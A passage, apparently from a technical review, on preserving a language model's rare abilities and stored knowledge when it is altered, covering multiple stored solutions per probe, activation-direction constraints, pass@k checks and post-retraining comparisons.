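| Internal activations | facts and methods that a shared shift would hide | direct for ordinary accuracy, in Null-Basis LoRA; carried over from Palit and colleagues for hidden facts |
| Performance after brief retraining | knowledge that survives when ordinary responses fail | carried over from Zheng and colleagues |

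Matching all next-token probabilities protects the alternatives at each position in a probe text, but not what the model would write after choosing one of them. If the model uses a particular method in 2 per cent of its solutions, one stored solution has a 2 per cent chance of containing it, while 256 stored solutions to the same problem have a 99 per cent chance of including it at least once. Storing several solutions per problem may therefore preserve rare abilities better than storing one solution each for several times as many problems. Li and colleagues tried a version with only 692 probe questions but eight stored answers to each. On both SQL benchmarks, it preserved more of the model's success rate within 16 attempts than their main version did. However, the questions were also easier for the original model, so the number of answers may not explain the difference.

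The texts sampled for an activation constraint can also miss some solutions, but the constraint can still protect those solutions if they use the same directions as the sampled texts. Fang and colleagues found that their estimate of these directions largely stabilises beyond 512 mathematics examples, but the estimate could still omit a direction that only one rare method uses. High accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't rule out that omission, so a test of rare abilities would have to compare pass@k before and after the model is altered.

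Holding a model's post-retraining performance fixed is the least practical option. The trainer would have to simulate the retraining repeatedly while altering the model, and the model could meet the constraint even if its ordinary responses failed, as long as retraining could restore them. Post-retraining performance is more useful as a final check. A developer can briefly retrain copies of the original and altered models in the same way, then compare them on problems that neither the alteration nor the retraining used.
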